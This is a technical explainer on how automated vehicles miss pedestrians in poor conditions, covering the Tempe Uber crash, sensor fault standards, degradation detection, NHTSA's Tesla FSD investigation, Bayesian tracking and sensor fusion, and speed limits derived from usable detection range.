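### How changing classes contributed to the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the driving system reported no sensor failure. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reconstructed the events from the software's records, the vehicle's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was about 110 m away.

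The software predicted an object's path from its class and its past positions. Each class had typical goals, so a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. An object of unknown class, labelled "other", had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its past positions and began again:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
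|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the test vehicle's path |

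The software never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so continuously, it might have predicted that she would cross, although it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. At 3.9 seconds it had kept only 0.3 seconds of her movement. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved about 40 cm sideways in that time, in a lane 4.1 m wide. Without the resets, the software would have had three seconds of movement, or roughly 4 m, when it first labelled her as a bicycle.

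The vehicle could still have stopped 2.6 seconds before impact. Its recorded speeds imply that it was then about 50 m from the pedestrian, and it needed about 42 m to stop, even with the software limiting braking to 7 m/s² and restricting how fast it could build up. When the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, she was about 22 m away.

The software then waited another second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, without alerting the operator. By the end of it, the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. The software was not designed to brake as hard as it could just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Removing the delay alone would probably have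 changed little. If braking had begun at 1.2 seconds and built up at the permitted rate, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph instead of 39.

Other failures besides the resets contributed to the crash. The design relied on a human operator to intervene in an emergency, but she was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. The NTSB also criticised Uber for inadequate oversight and safety culture. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision.

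A recall test that ignored class would have counted the woman as detected for most of those 5.6 seconds. Testing for this kind of error requires following one object through time and comparing its predicted path with its actual path.

### Broken sensors and sensors that are not good enough

In Tempe, the sensors worked and the software followed its design, but the design could not handle a person pushing a bicycle across the road. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards of this kind, in which a system works as designed but is insufficient for the situation. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

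ISO 26262 distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a lidar laser that has lost power. It can lead to an error, which is a difference between a measured value and the correct one, such as a missing point on a pedestrian. An error can lead to a failure, in which the system can no longer perform an intended function, such as detecting people at 50 m.

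Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the problems of outward-looking sensors into five categories by origin, with the same categories for cameras, lidar and radar. They use "fault" loosely, to include fog and glare:

| Category | Examples | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead camera pixels, weak lidar laser | ISO 26262 |
| Calibration | Misaligned radar, drift caused by temperature | ISO 26262 |
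| Software | Errors in a camera's image processing | ISO 26262 |
| Environmental | Fog, rain, glare, indirect radar reflections | ISO 21448 |
| Synergistic | Several causes acting together | Often both |

The synergistic category matters because two problems that are tolerable separately can together cause a miss. In the earlier lidar example, a dark surface at 25 m returned four times the detectable minimum in clear air. Light fog with a visibility of 165 m reduces the return to 41% of that, or 1.6 times the minimum. Halving the laser's power in clear air reduces the return to twice the minimum. With both, the return is 0.8 times the minimum, and the lidar misses the surface.

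The two standards also call for different remedies. A self-test can find a weak laser, and a workshop can replace it. But a working lidar in fog passes every hardware test, so the vehicle has to measure the conditions and either drive within the lidar's reduced range or stop using the sensor.

Possenti and colleagues also released software that adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to recordings (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each at four levels of severity. It labels every affected frame with the fault's category, its severity and the affected part of the sensor, so a team can check whether its monitoring detects the fault. The software reproduces symptoms instead of simulating their physical causes. Possenti and colleagues illustrate the results on real recordings but don't measure how well any monitor detects the faults.

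### How a vehicle can detect its own degradation

An obstacle list can be empty because the road is clear or because the detector has stopped finding obstacles, so a vehicle cannot tell from the list alone that visibility has dropped. Degradation detection uses other evidence in the sensor data.

By day, software can estimate β from image contrast by measuring how quickly the brightness difference between a white lane marking and the road shrinks with distance. If the difference is 60 levels at 10 m and 30 levels at 30 m, then β = ln(60/30)/(30 − 10), or 0.035 per metre, and visibility is about 86 m. Worn paint, shadows or headlights can distort the estimate, and the method doesn't work on unmarked roads. To detect glare, the software can count saturated pixels.

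Dirt on the lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past it, so software can look for patches that remain blurred or unchanged over several seconds of driving. This doesn't work while the car is stationary, and clear sky can be as featureless as mud. Tesla improved its camera-blockage detection for snow and condensation in 2025, according to Particle's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Smart Summon Probe After Low-Speed Incidents, Citing Software Fixes*. Those updates were for Smart Summon, which moves a parked car at low speed, so they don't show how well Tesla's system detects fog or glare on a highway.

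Lidar software can monitor the number, spacing and strength of the returns, all of which change in fog. But driving out of a narrow street into open country also reduces the number of returns, so no single statistic is enough.

*When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) combines twelve measurements for a robot that navigates tunnels. Six describe the number and density of lidar points, and two describe their intensity. The others are the age of the latest scan, the movement of the point cloud's centre, the robot's rate of turn, and the distance between the positions calculated from lidar and from radar.

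They feed these measurements to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Because they trained it only on scans from clear air, it should reconstruct unfamiliar data poorly. For a window F of W successive scans and its reconstruction F̂, the error is:

e = ‖F − F̂‖² / (12·W)

The software declares the lidar degraded if the recent average of e exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors in the clear-air training data, or if no new scan has arrived for 1.5 seconds. It then uses the radar position until the lidar recovers. Training it requires no labeled examples of smoke.

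The method was tested on four drives through two tunnel routes, each with clear air and with dense artificial smoke. In clear air, the robot kept using its lidar. In smoke, the lidar's position estimate became distorted on one route, and the lidar stopped delivering scans on the other. The software switched to radar both times. The method worked better in smoke with a smaller set of measurements than with all twelve.

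The smoke results don't show how accurately the method estimated the robot's position, because the tunnels had no independent position measurement. Mukherjee and colleagues used the radar estimate as the reference in smoke, so the method scored well whenever it switched to radar.

The method would also need to react faster on a road. The lidar delivered about five scans per second, so each 100-scan window covered about 20 seconds, and the average of the last 50 errors covered about 10. A severe change can push the average over the limit much sooner, but a gradual one may take many seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 139 m in 10 seconds. Even in the 1.5 seconds allowed for missing scans, it would travel 21 m. The study also tested whether the robot could determine its position, which is separate from whether it could still detect a pedestrian.

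Disagreement between sensors can reveal a lost object more directly. If radar tracks a vehicle 60 m ahead and the camera detector reports nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. A single disagreement may come from a radar echo off a bridge, but repeated disagreements about ordinary traffic suggest that the camera's range has shrunk. The software has to compare the sensors' results before merging them because, as Possenti and colleagues note, fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it.

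A car with only cameras cannot make this comparison with another kind of sensor. It can compare images from cameras with overlapping views, which may reveal a dirty lens, but fog affects all the cameras.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone to detect the road and other traffic. Despite its name, it is a driver-assistance system. The driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary, and so needs to know when the cameras are no longer reliable. Tesla introduced degradation detection when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021.

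NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) states that a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian in one crash, that another involved a reported injury, and that about 2.41 million vehicles were affected.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and names six more recent incidents for review. In 2024, NHTSA asked whether FSD reacted properly to reduced visibility. The investigation now focuses on a narrower alleged defect, which is that FSD's degradation detection fails to recognise the problem and warn the driver appropriately.

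According to NHTSA's preliminary findings, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. In additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, the warning was absent or too late for the driver to react. In all of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and missing something in the vehicle's path is the most dangerous kind of error.

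The wording does not show how often FSD failed to detect glare or other poor visibility, and how often it detected the problem but warned too late. The first failure needs better monitoring, and the second needs an earlier alert.

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. This suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six, and it might not have prevented the three. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

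The number of crashes is weak evidence of how common the problem is. NHTSA believes the count may omit some crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles would also require the distance driven in fog and glare, and interpreting that rate would require a comparison with people driving the same roads unaided.

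### What the regulator wants to know

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks for much of the missing evidence, including monthly mileage for each driving mode and the maximum distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver or disengage. These times would show whether warnings fail before or after FSD recognises the obstruction.

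The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. It excludes darkness that headlights can overcome and rain that wipers can handle, so the investigation is not a general test of FSD at night or in rain.

Two components named in the letter, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", appear to be trained classifiers. If so, they too may fail in conditions that were rare in training. NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in their training data, which thresholds they use, and how often they raise false alarms or miss a degraded state.

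NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A quieter alert might annoy drivers less, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen could miss it. NHTSA presents no evidence in the letter that the change contributed to any of the nine crashes. It also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused FSD to miss more real hazards.

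The request that attracted the most attention was for an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the document isn't public, and the title alone doesn't show what the company tested or concluded.

### The case for cameras alone

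Cameras, unlike radar, provide enough detail to recognise signs, lane markings and gestures. Using only one type of sensor also means the software doesn't have to resolve conflicts between different types. Radar's coarse angular resolution can make a bridge or a roadside sign appear to be in the lane, and a car that relies on such echoes will brake for obstacles that aren't there.

The history of phantom braking in Teslas only weakly supports this argument. The decline in incidents coincided with Tesla's move away from radar in mid-2021 and its software updates of February and March 2022, according to The Brake Report. But the surge in complaints began in November 2021, after Tesla had started removing radar, so the software updates fit the timing of the decline better.

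On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that its "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Using the camera's raw light measurements could preserve differences in brightness that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot recover detail from saturated pixels or restore light that fog or dust has scattered before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that use the feature.

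In reply to a post saying that Tesla's FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's own account claimed that it can drive in whiteout conditions. NHTSA quotes both statements and asks Tesla whether they match what the system can do. A video of one successful drive through snow would not settle this, because it does not show how often FSD misses a vehicle in the same conditions.

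Musk was reportedly less categorical in private messages, where he acknowledged that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available at the time. This account comes from 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, and is not a finding of the investigation.

Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of users in November 2026. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better speed handling in bad weather. The notes include no separate figures for fog, glare or dust, and don't mention degradation warnings. They also list less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles, which could make it harder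 for drivers to act on a late warning. NHTSA (2025) had already objected to messages that recommended engaging the system when the driver might not be able to supervise it continuously.

### Where the case stands

An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall (Electrek, 2026). The agency has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect and still calls the defect "alleged". The analysis was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

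Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. These include the answers on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the trade-off between false braking and missed hazards.

Outsiders may not be able to check those answers even after Tesla submits them. When Tesla answered follow-up questions in 2025, it claimed confidentiality for the entire response. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists.

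## Combining evidence over time and across sensors

A camera detector may report a pedestrian with a score of 0.8 in one frame and miss her in the next, while the lidar has a cluster at her position in both. The planner needs a single estimate from these outputs. A tracker can supply it by maintaining an estimate of the probability that each track corresponds to a real object, called the track's existence probability.

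### Updating the existence probability

How much a missed frame should lower this probability depends on how often the detector normally finds such an object. Let r be the existence probability before the frame. Let p_D be the detection probability, the chance that the detector reports the object in one frame if it is there. Ignoring phantoms, a frame without a detection has two explanations. Either the object exists and the detector missed it, with probability r(1 − p_D), or there is no object, with probability 1 − r. Bayes' rule gives the new existence probability:

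r' = r(1 − p_D) / (1 − r + r(1 − p_D))

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *OptiPMB*, use this formula in a tracker for automated vehicles. The table applies it to a pedestrian whose track starts at 0.90, first with a detector that finds such people 90% of the time and then in fog that has cut this to 40%:

| Frames missed in a row | p_D = 0.9 | p_D = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
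| 3 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.41 |

*Extended Existence Probability Using Digital Maps for Object Verification* (Gies, Posselt and colleagues, 2020) describes a driving stack that forwards only tracks above a minimum existence probability. With a minimum of 0.5, a tracker that still assumed a 90% chance of detection in the fog would drop the pedestrian after one missed frame, whereas a tracker using the correct value would keep her for four.

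A detection raises the probability r less when phantoms are common. It multiplies the odds, r/(1 − r), by p_D/p_F, where p_F is the chance of a phantom at that position in one frame. Suppose a new track starts at r = 0.10. In clear air, with p_D = 0.9 and p_F = 0.05, each detection multiplies the odds by 18, so the first raises the probability to 0.67 and the second to 0.97. If snow close to the car lowers p_D to 0.4 and raises p_F to 0.3, the first detection raises the probability only to 0.13.

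Some trackers account for phantoms only when they start a track. In Ding and colleagues' tracker, a detection matched to an existing track sets the track's existence probability to 1, so a patch of spray near a lost track can revive it. *Pedestrian Tracking by Probabilistic Data Association and Correspondence Embeddings* (2019) instead includes the density of phantoms in every update.

If the detector is calibrated, its confidence score can refine the calculation. For a box with score s, the odds are multiplied again by s/(1 − s) and divided by π/(1 − π), where π is the share of all the detector's boxes that are correct. Suppose the probability for the pedestrian's track has fallen to 0.47, p_D/p_F is 8, and 60% of boxes are correct. A box at her predicted position with a score of 0.3 raises the probability to 0.67. A score threshold of 0.5 would have discarded this box and recorded another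 miss. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (Krejčí, Kost and colleagues, 2025) reviews trackers including ByteTrack, which keeps low-scoring boxes for matching.

A map can also provide evidence. Gies and colleagues lower the probability of tracks inside building outlines, because reflections from glass facades create false detections there, and raise it for tracks on or near a road. In tests on real recordings, this reduced false tracks while retaining the real ones.

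### Detection probability by distance, occlusion and visibility

Krejčí and colleagues note that many trackers use a constant detection probability, p_D. A constant value is too high for a distant pedestrian in fog and too low for a car 10 m ahead in sunshine, so the tracker drops the pedestrian too soon and keeps a phantom car too long.

Onyenweaku and colleagues measured miss rates on KITTI of 3% for fully visible pedestrians and 27% for largely hidden ones. If these rates applied to each frame, one miss would lower the estimated probability that a tracked pedestrian is present from 0.90 to 0.21 for a fully visible pedestrian, but only to 0.71 for a largely hidden one.

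Recall is only a rough substitute for p_D because some of the misses may be people the detector never finds. Someone it has already found several times is probably easier to detect than most, so p_D for that person is likely to be higher than the average recall. A team can measure p_D directly by recording, at each distance and visibility, how often the detector finds a detected person again in the next frame.

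For lidar, the expected number of points on an object may predict detection better than the weather does. Yang and Bos found that points per car and distance together accounted for about 40–50% of the feature importance in models that predicted whether a detector would find a car. Detection had a correlation of about 0.3 with points and about −0.3 with distance. They studied only cars in snow, so the result may not hold for pedestrians in fog.

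Ding and colleagues lower the detection probability p_D when few lidar points fall inside the box where a track should be. This helps keep the tracks of people who have walked behind a car, but a false track's box also contains few points because nothing is there. The software can separate these cases by checking the beams aimed at the box. If they hit a nearer object, that object is blocking the view of the box. If they pass through the box and hit something behind it, the box is probably empty. In fog, the beams may produce no returns, which is weak evidence either way.

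The existence of the object blocking the view may also be uncertain. Suppose a van would completely hide the pedestrian, but the van's track has an existence probability of 0.6. Krejčí and colleagues average over both possibilities. If the pedestrian's p_D is 0.9 without the van, its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and a miss lowers her track's existence probability from 0.90 to 0.85. Simpler methods treat the van as either certainly present, which leaves that probability at 0.90, or absent, which lowers it to 0.47. Krejčí and colleagues report better tracking than comparable methods on video, though not specifically in bad weather.

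When the van certainly hides her, p_D is zero and missed frames carry no information. Her track still weakens because she may have walked away. *An Overview of Particle Methods for Random Finite Set Models* (2016) gives the usual prediction between frames:

r⁺ = p_S·r + p_B·(1 − r)

Here p_S is the probability that an existing object remains, and p_B is the probability that a new one appears. With p_S = 0.99, p_B = 0 and ten frames per second, a track's existence probability falls from 0.90 to 0.81 after one second and to 0.54 after five. A low p_S could therefore delete the track of someone who is waiting behind the van.

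### Successive frames are not independent

The updates above treat every frame as new evidence, but the cause of one miss, such as low contrast or a raindrop on the lens, often persists into the next frame.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that something hides a person for a whole run of frames, and that the detector finds her in 90% of frames when nothing hides her. The chance of missing her n times in a row is 0.1 + 0.9·0.1ⁿ. If the probability that she is present starts at 0.90, it falls to 0.63 after one miss and 0.48 after three, then levels off at 0.47. Treating the frames as independent would lower it to 0.01 after three misses.

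False detections can also persist across frames. If spray causes one in 5% of frames and the frames are independent, three in a row should occur in about one of every 8,000 sets of three frames. But if the same plume stays in view throughout, three in a row are nearly as likely as one. A tracker that multiplies the odds by the full likelihood ratio for each detection will soon assign a probability close to 1 that the spray is a vehicle.

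The same dependence affects test results. Ikeda and colleagues describe the frames within each of their fog sequences as strongly correlated, so they assigned one difficulty level to each sequence. Their 7,527 frames come from 58 sequences, so the number of independent samples is closer to 58 than to 7,527.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) questions whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 frames out of 60 has failed, and argues that only errors affecting driving safety should count. The answer also depends on whether the misses are consecutive. At ten frames per second, a car at 50 km/h travels 21 m during 15 misses in a row.

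### What waiting for confirmation costs

A tracker that waits for several detections to filter out phantoms reacts later to real people. The table gives the average distance that a car at 50 km/h travels before it confirms a pedestrian, at ten frames per second and with independent frames:

| Rule | p_D = 0.9 | p_D = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | 1.5 m | 3.5 m |
| Two in a row | 3.3 m | 12 m |
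| Three in a row | 5.2 m | 34 m |
| Three in total | 4.6 m | 10 m |

Requiring three detections in a row adds little delay in clear air, but in fog the car travels more than its stopping distance before the requirement is met. Requiring three detections in total, even if they aren't consecutive, reduces the delay by about 70% but accepts more false detections. These figures are averages, and persistent misses make some delays much longer. A fixed one-second wait, like the one in Uber's software at Tempe, would add another 14 m of travel.

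A tracker can use an existence probability to adjust how long it waits before confirming an object. One frame may be enough when a high-scoring box and a dense lidar cluster appear at the same position, while a faint group of lidar points among snowflakes may require several more frames.

### Accepting either sensor or requiring both

A system with a camera and a lidar can accept any object that either sensor detects, or only objects that both detect. Suppose the camera misses 20% of pedestrians, the lidar misses 30%, and the misses are independent. Accepting a detection from either sensor misses only the pedestrians that both sensors miss, which is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. Requiring both sensors to detect a pedestrian finds 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, so it misses 44%.

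Phantoms respond in the opposite way. Suppose the camera produces one at a given position in 5% of frames and the lidar does so in 10%:

| Errors | Misses, either sensor | Misses, both required | Phantoms, either sensor | Phantoms, both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 44% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| Perfectly correlated | 20% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

With perfect correlation, the lidar in this example misses everyone the camera misses, as well as some others, so adding it finds nobody new. The miss rates of the two rules always add to 50% here, so correlation raises the miss rate of the either-sensor rule by as much as it lowers that of the rule requiring both sensors.

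Accepting a detection from either sensor is usually safer for objects in the vehicle's path, because missing a real object is more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there. But the vehicle would then brake for any cloud of spray that the lidar detects as an object, so the tracker still needs to weigh the evidence.

### Why fog correlates the misses

Fog dims the light that both sensors depend on, so their misses tend to occur together. This raises the number of shared misses even if the sensors fail independently within each type of weather. Suppose 20% of pedestrians appear in fog:

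| Condition | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (80% of pedestrians) | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Fog (20% of pedestrians) | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Overall | 20% | 30% | 10% |

Each sensor's overall miss rate is the same as before, but the share of people missed by both is now 10% instead of 6%, and it is 42% in fog. Distance and dark clothing also make some people in fog hard for both sensors to detect, so the true share missed by both would probably be higher.

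*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) notes that fog, heavy rain and snow cause errors in both cameras and lidar, but that the errors differ in kind. This difference helps when the camera misses a car and the lidar only adds false points, but much less in dense fog, where the lidars in Bijelic and colleagues' chamber tests also lost real targets.

Separate neural networks can also fail together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found correlated errors between networks and concluded that engineers cannot assume their errors are independent, even when the networks use different data. It did not directly measure how errors correlate between cameras, lidar and radar.

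Radar is more useful in this situation because fog barely affects it. The 2017 paper also describes a majority rule over sensing subsystems. If the radar misses 20% of people in any weather, a two-out-of-three vote would miss about 7% in the example's clear conditions but 51% in fog, far more than the radar alone, because the two impaired sensors outvote it. A vote with equal weights therefore works worst in the conditions the team added the radar to handle.

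### Matching boxes to clusters

The Hungarian racing car matches a cluster to a box if the cluster's centre falls inside the box. On a street, several clusters may fall inside the same box, and comparing sizes can help to choose between them. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7 m tall pedestrian 20 m ahead and 2 m to the left appears 100 pixels left of the image centre and 85 pixels tall. The cluster from a wall at 30 m in the same direction also falls inside her box, but the box's height fits the nearer cluster.

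*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the same procedure for matching detections to tracks. Gating first rules out pairs that are too far apart. The software then scores each remaining pair, with lower scores for better matches, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the set of matches with the lowest total. Suppose cluster A scores 2 with box 1 and 3 with box 2, while cluster B scores 3 with box 1 and 9 with box 2. The algorithm matches A with box 2 and B with box 1, for a total of 6, whereas taking the lowest-scoring pair first would match A with box 1 and B with box 2, for a total of 11.

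In a crowd, even the best-scoring set of matches between detections and tracks may be wrong. Probabilistic data association updates each track with a weighted mixture of all nearby detections instead of choosing one. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several possible histories and discards the unlikely ones later.

If the camera is misaligned, its detections no longer match the lidar clusters, even though both sensors still appear to work normally. A 1° turn shifts the image by 17 pixels, but a pedestrian at 60 m is only 8 pixels wide, so her lidar cluster falls outside her bounding box. A system that requires both sensors to agree would then miss her, and one that accepts either might report two people. Possenti and colleagues warn that weighting the sensors differently cannot correct such an offset.

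### Keeping unmatched clusters

A lidar cluster without a matching camera box may still be something the vehicle could hit. If the camera detector's training data contained no pallets, its probability of detecting one (p_D) is close to zero, so a missing box is almost no evidence about whether a pallet is there. The tracker should keep such a cluster as an unknown obstacle and use the lidar evidence to decide whether it is real.

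*LiDAR and Camera Detection Fusion* applies this idea to an industrial vehicle that has to stay out of areas marked by reflective beacons. The system uses YOLO boxes to reject lidar false positives, such as workers' safety vests. A separate "front guard" reports anything directly ahead that remains after ground removal, whether or not the camera recognises it. The vehicle's top speed is about 5 m/s, so a false stop does little harm. On a motorway, the same rule would need better filtering of snow and spray.

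An occupancy grid is another way to keep unknown objects. It divides the surroundings into cells and records which ones the sensors have measured as occupied or free. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) uses one to check the main object list for missed and phantom objects, and notes that this check requires a redundant sensor source. A grid built from the same faulty lidar data would repeat the error.

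The software should also keep a camera box that has no matching lidar cluster, especially in fog, where the lidar may lose a person in a dark coat before the camera does. The person's distance is less certain in this case because the software has to estimate it from the image.

### Weighting sensors by condition

The Bayesian update can replace fixed rules by using a separate p_D and p_F for each sensor in the current conditions. Suppose the prior probability that a pedestrian exists at some location is 0.30, the lidar reports a pedestrian-sized cluster there, and the camera reports nothing. With a lidar p_D of 0.7 and p_F of 10%, the cluster multiplies the odds by 7. The missing camera box multiplies them by (1 − p_D)/(1 − p_F), using the camera's p_D and its p_F of 5%. By day, with a camera p_D of 0.8, the existence probability becomes 0.39. A missing box is weaker evidence at night because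 the camera misses more pedestrians. If its p_D is then 0.36, the recall that Mahin and colleagues measured for people on ACDC, the existence probability becomes 0.67.

Multiplying these factors assumes that the sensors err independently once the software has accounted for the conditions. If the same fog makes both sensors miss people, the tracker should give the two misses less weight than two independent ones. The tracker also needs a reliable estimate of visibility, since the wrong p_D could make it give more weight to the wrong sensor.

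### Camera, lidar and radar in real bad weather

Some systems combine the sensors' data inside one neural network instead of first producing a list of objects from each sensor. Weak signals from two sensors can then add up to a detection even if neither would have passed its own threshold. However, the network has to learn when to ignore a sensor.

*RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) tested this on K-Radar, a collection of real drives recorded with cameras, lidar and radar that also measures height. The method adds a camera to L4DR, an existing network that combines lidar and radar. It estimates the reliability R of each part of the image on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image features there by 0.2 + 0.8R, so a patch covered by snow can keep as little as 20% of its normal influence.

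To train this estimate, they labelled each recording by whether its images were clear, partly obscured or completely obscured. The network learned to match camera features with lidar and radar features from the same place when the images were clear, and to separate them when the images were completely obscured. How closely the features matched then served as the training target for reliability.

The table gives average precision for cars, with boxes compared from above at a required overlap of 50%:

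| Test images | Lidar and radar | Camera added, trained jointly | Camera added with RAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.5 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Fog | 89.7 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| Rain | 78.2 | 78.4 | 82.6 |
| Heavy snow | 53.8 | 53.2 | 60.4 |
| Camera clear | 77.0 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Camera partly obscured | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.1 |
| Camera completely obscured | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |

Simply adding the camera helped when the image was clear but reduced accuracy when snow, rain or fog obscured it completely. Accuracy fell much more in 3D-LRF, another lidar and radar network, from 38.8 to 25.4. RAF avoided nearly all of this loss in both networks. It could not improve on lidar and radar alone when the image was completely obscured, because the image then contained no useful information about the cars.

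The reliability estimate needed its own training target. When Park and colleagues let the network learn the weights only from its detection errors, average precision fell from 78.6 to 76.4. Training the estimate with its own labels raised precision to 80.2, and allowing for small misalignments between the camera and the other sensors raised it to 82.0.

Lidar still helped in bad weather. Adding it to CRN, a network that combines camera and radar, raised average precision from 66.3 to 87.1 in fog and from 40.4 to 49.1 in heavy snow. Park and colleagues did not report results for L4DR without radar, so we cannot tell how much the radar contributed.

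The fog scores are higher than those in normal weather, probably because the foggy recordings show easier traffic scenes. Comparing methods within each row is therefore more informative. The results cover only cars, and RAF estimates reliability only for the camera, so it cannot similarly reduce the influence of a lidar impaired by fog. RAF processes 4.2 frames per second, compared with 5.4 for lidar and radar alone. At RAF's rate, a car at 50 km/h travels 3.3 m between results.

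Combining everything in one network also makes failures harder to isolate. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* argues that a single combined channel has redundancy but no independence, and favours separate channels that can each operate the vehicle, such as one that uses only radar and lidar. If mud covers the camera, the radar and lidar channel can continue. Separate channels can't combine weak signals early, but the vehicle can compare their results to detect when one has stopped finding objects.

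## Setting speed and clearance when perception is uncertain

Even a stack with separate sensor channels will sometimes give the planner an obstacle list that omits a pedestrian. The planner cannot correct the list, but it controls the vehicle's speed and clearance near places where a pedestrian might be.

A box with a confidence score of 0.2 is probably a false detection, so the planner may slow gently instead of braking hard. But a low score or a missing box doesn't show that the road is clear, especially in fog, where the detector misses more people.

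Lidar beams that cross a space and return from the road beyond it are better evidence that the space is free. Where the beams return nothing, the planner should treat the space as unknown.

### The speed limit set by usable range

Usable range R is the distance within which the vehicle detects a given kind of object with a stated reliability in present conditions. To stop for an object first detected at that distance, the vehicle needs:

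R ≥ v·t + v²/(2a) + m

Here v is the speed, t the time from detection to braking, a the deceleration and m a margin. Solving for speed gives the limit:

v = √(a²t² + 2a(R − m)) − a·t

With R = 25 m, t = 0.5 s and no margin, the limit is about 52 km/h at 6 m/s² and 44 km/h at 4 m/s². A margin of 2 m lowers each by about 2 km/h. For other ranges, again without a margin:

| Usable range | Limit at 6 m/s² | Limit at 4 m/s² | Limit at 2 m/s² |
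|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 26 km/h | 19 km/h |
| 25 m | 52 km/h | 44 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 65 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 95 km/h | 68 km/h |

Snow can reduce both detection range and grip. If range falls from 100 m to 25 m and braking deceleration falls from 6 m/s² to 2 m/s², the highest speed at which the vehicle can stop within that range drops from 114 to 33 km/h.

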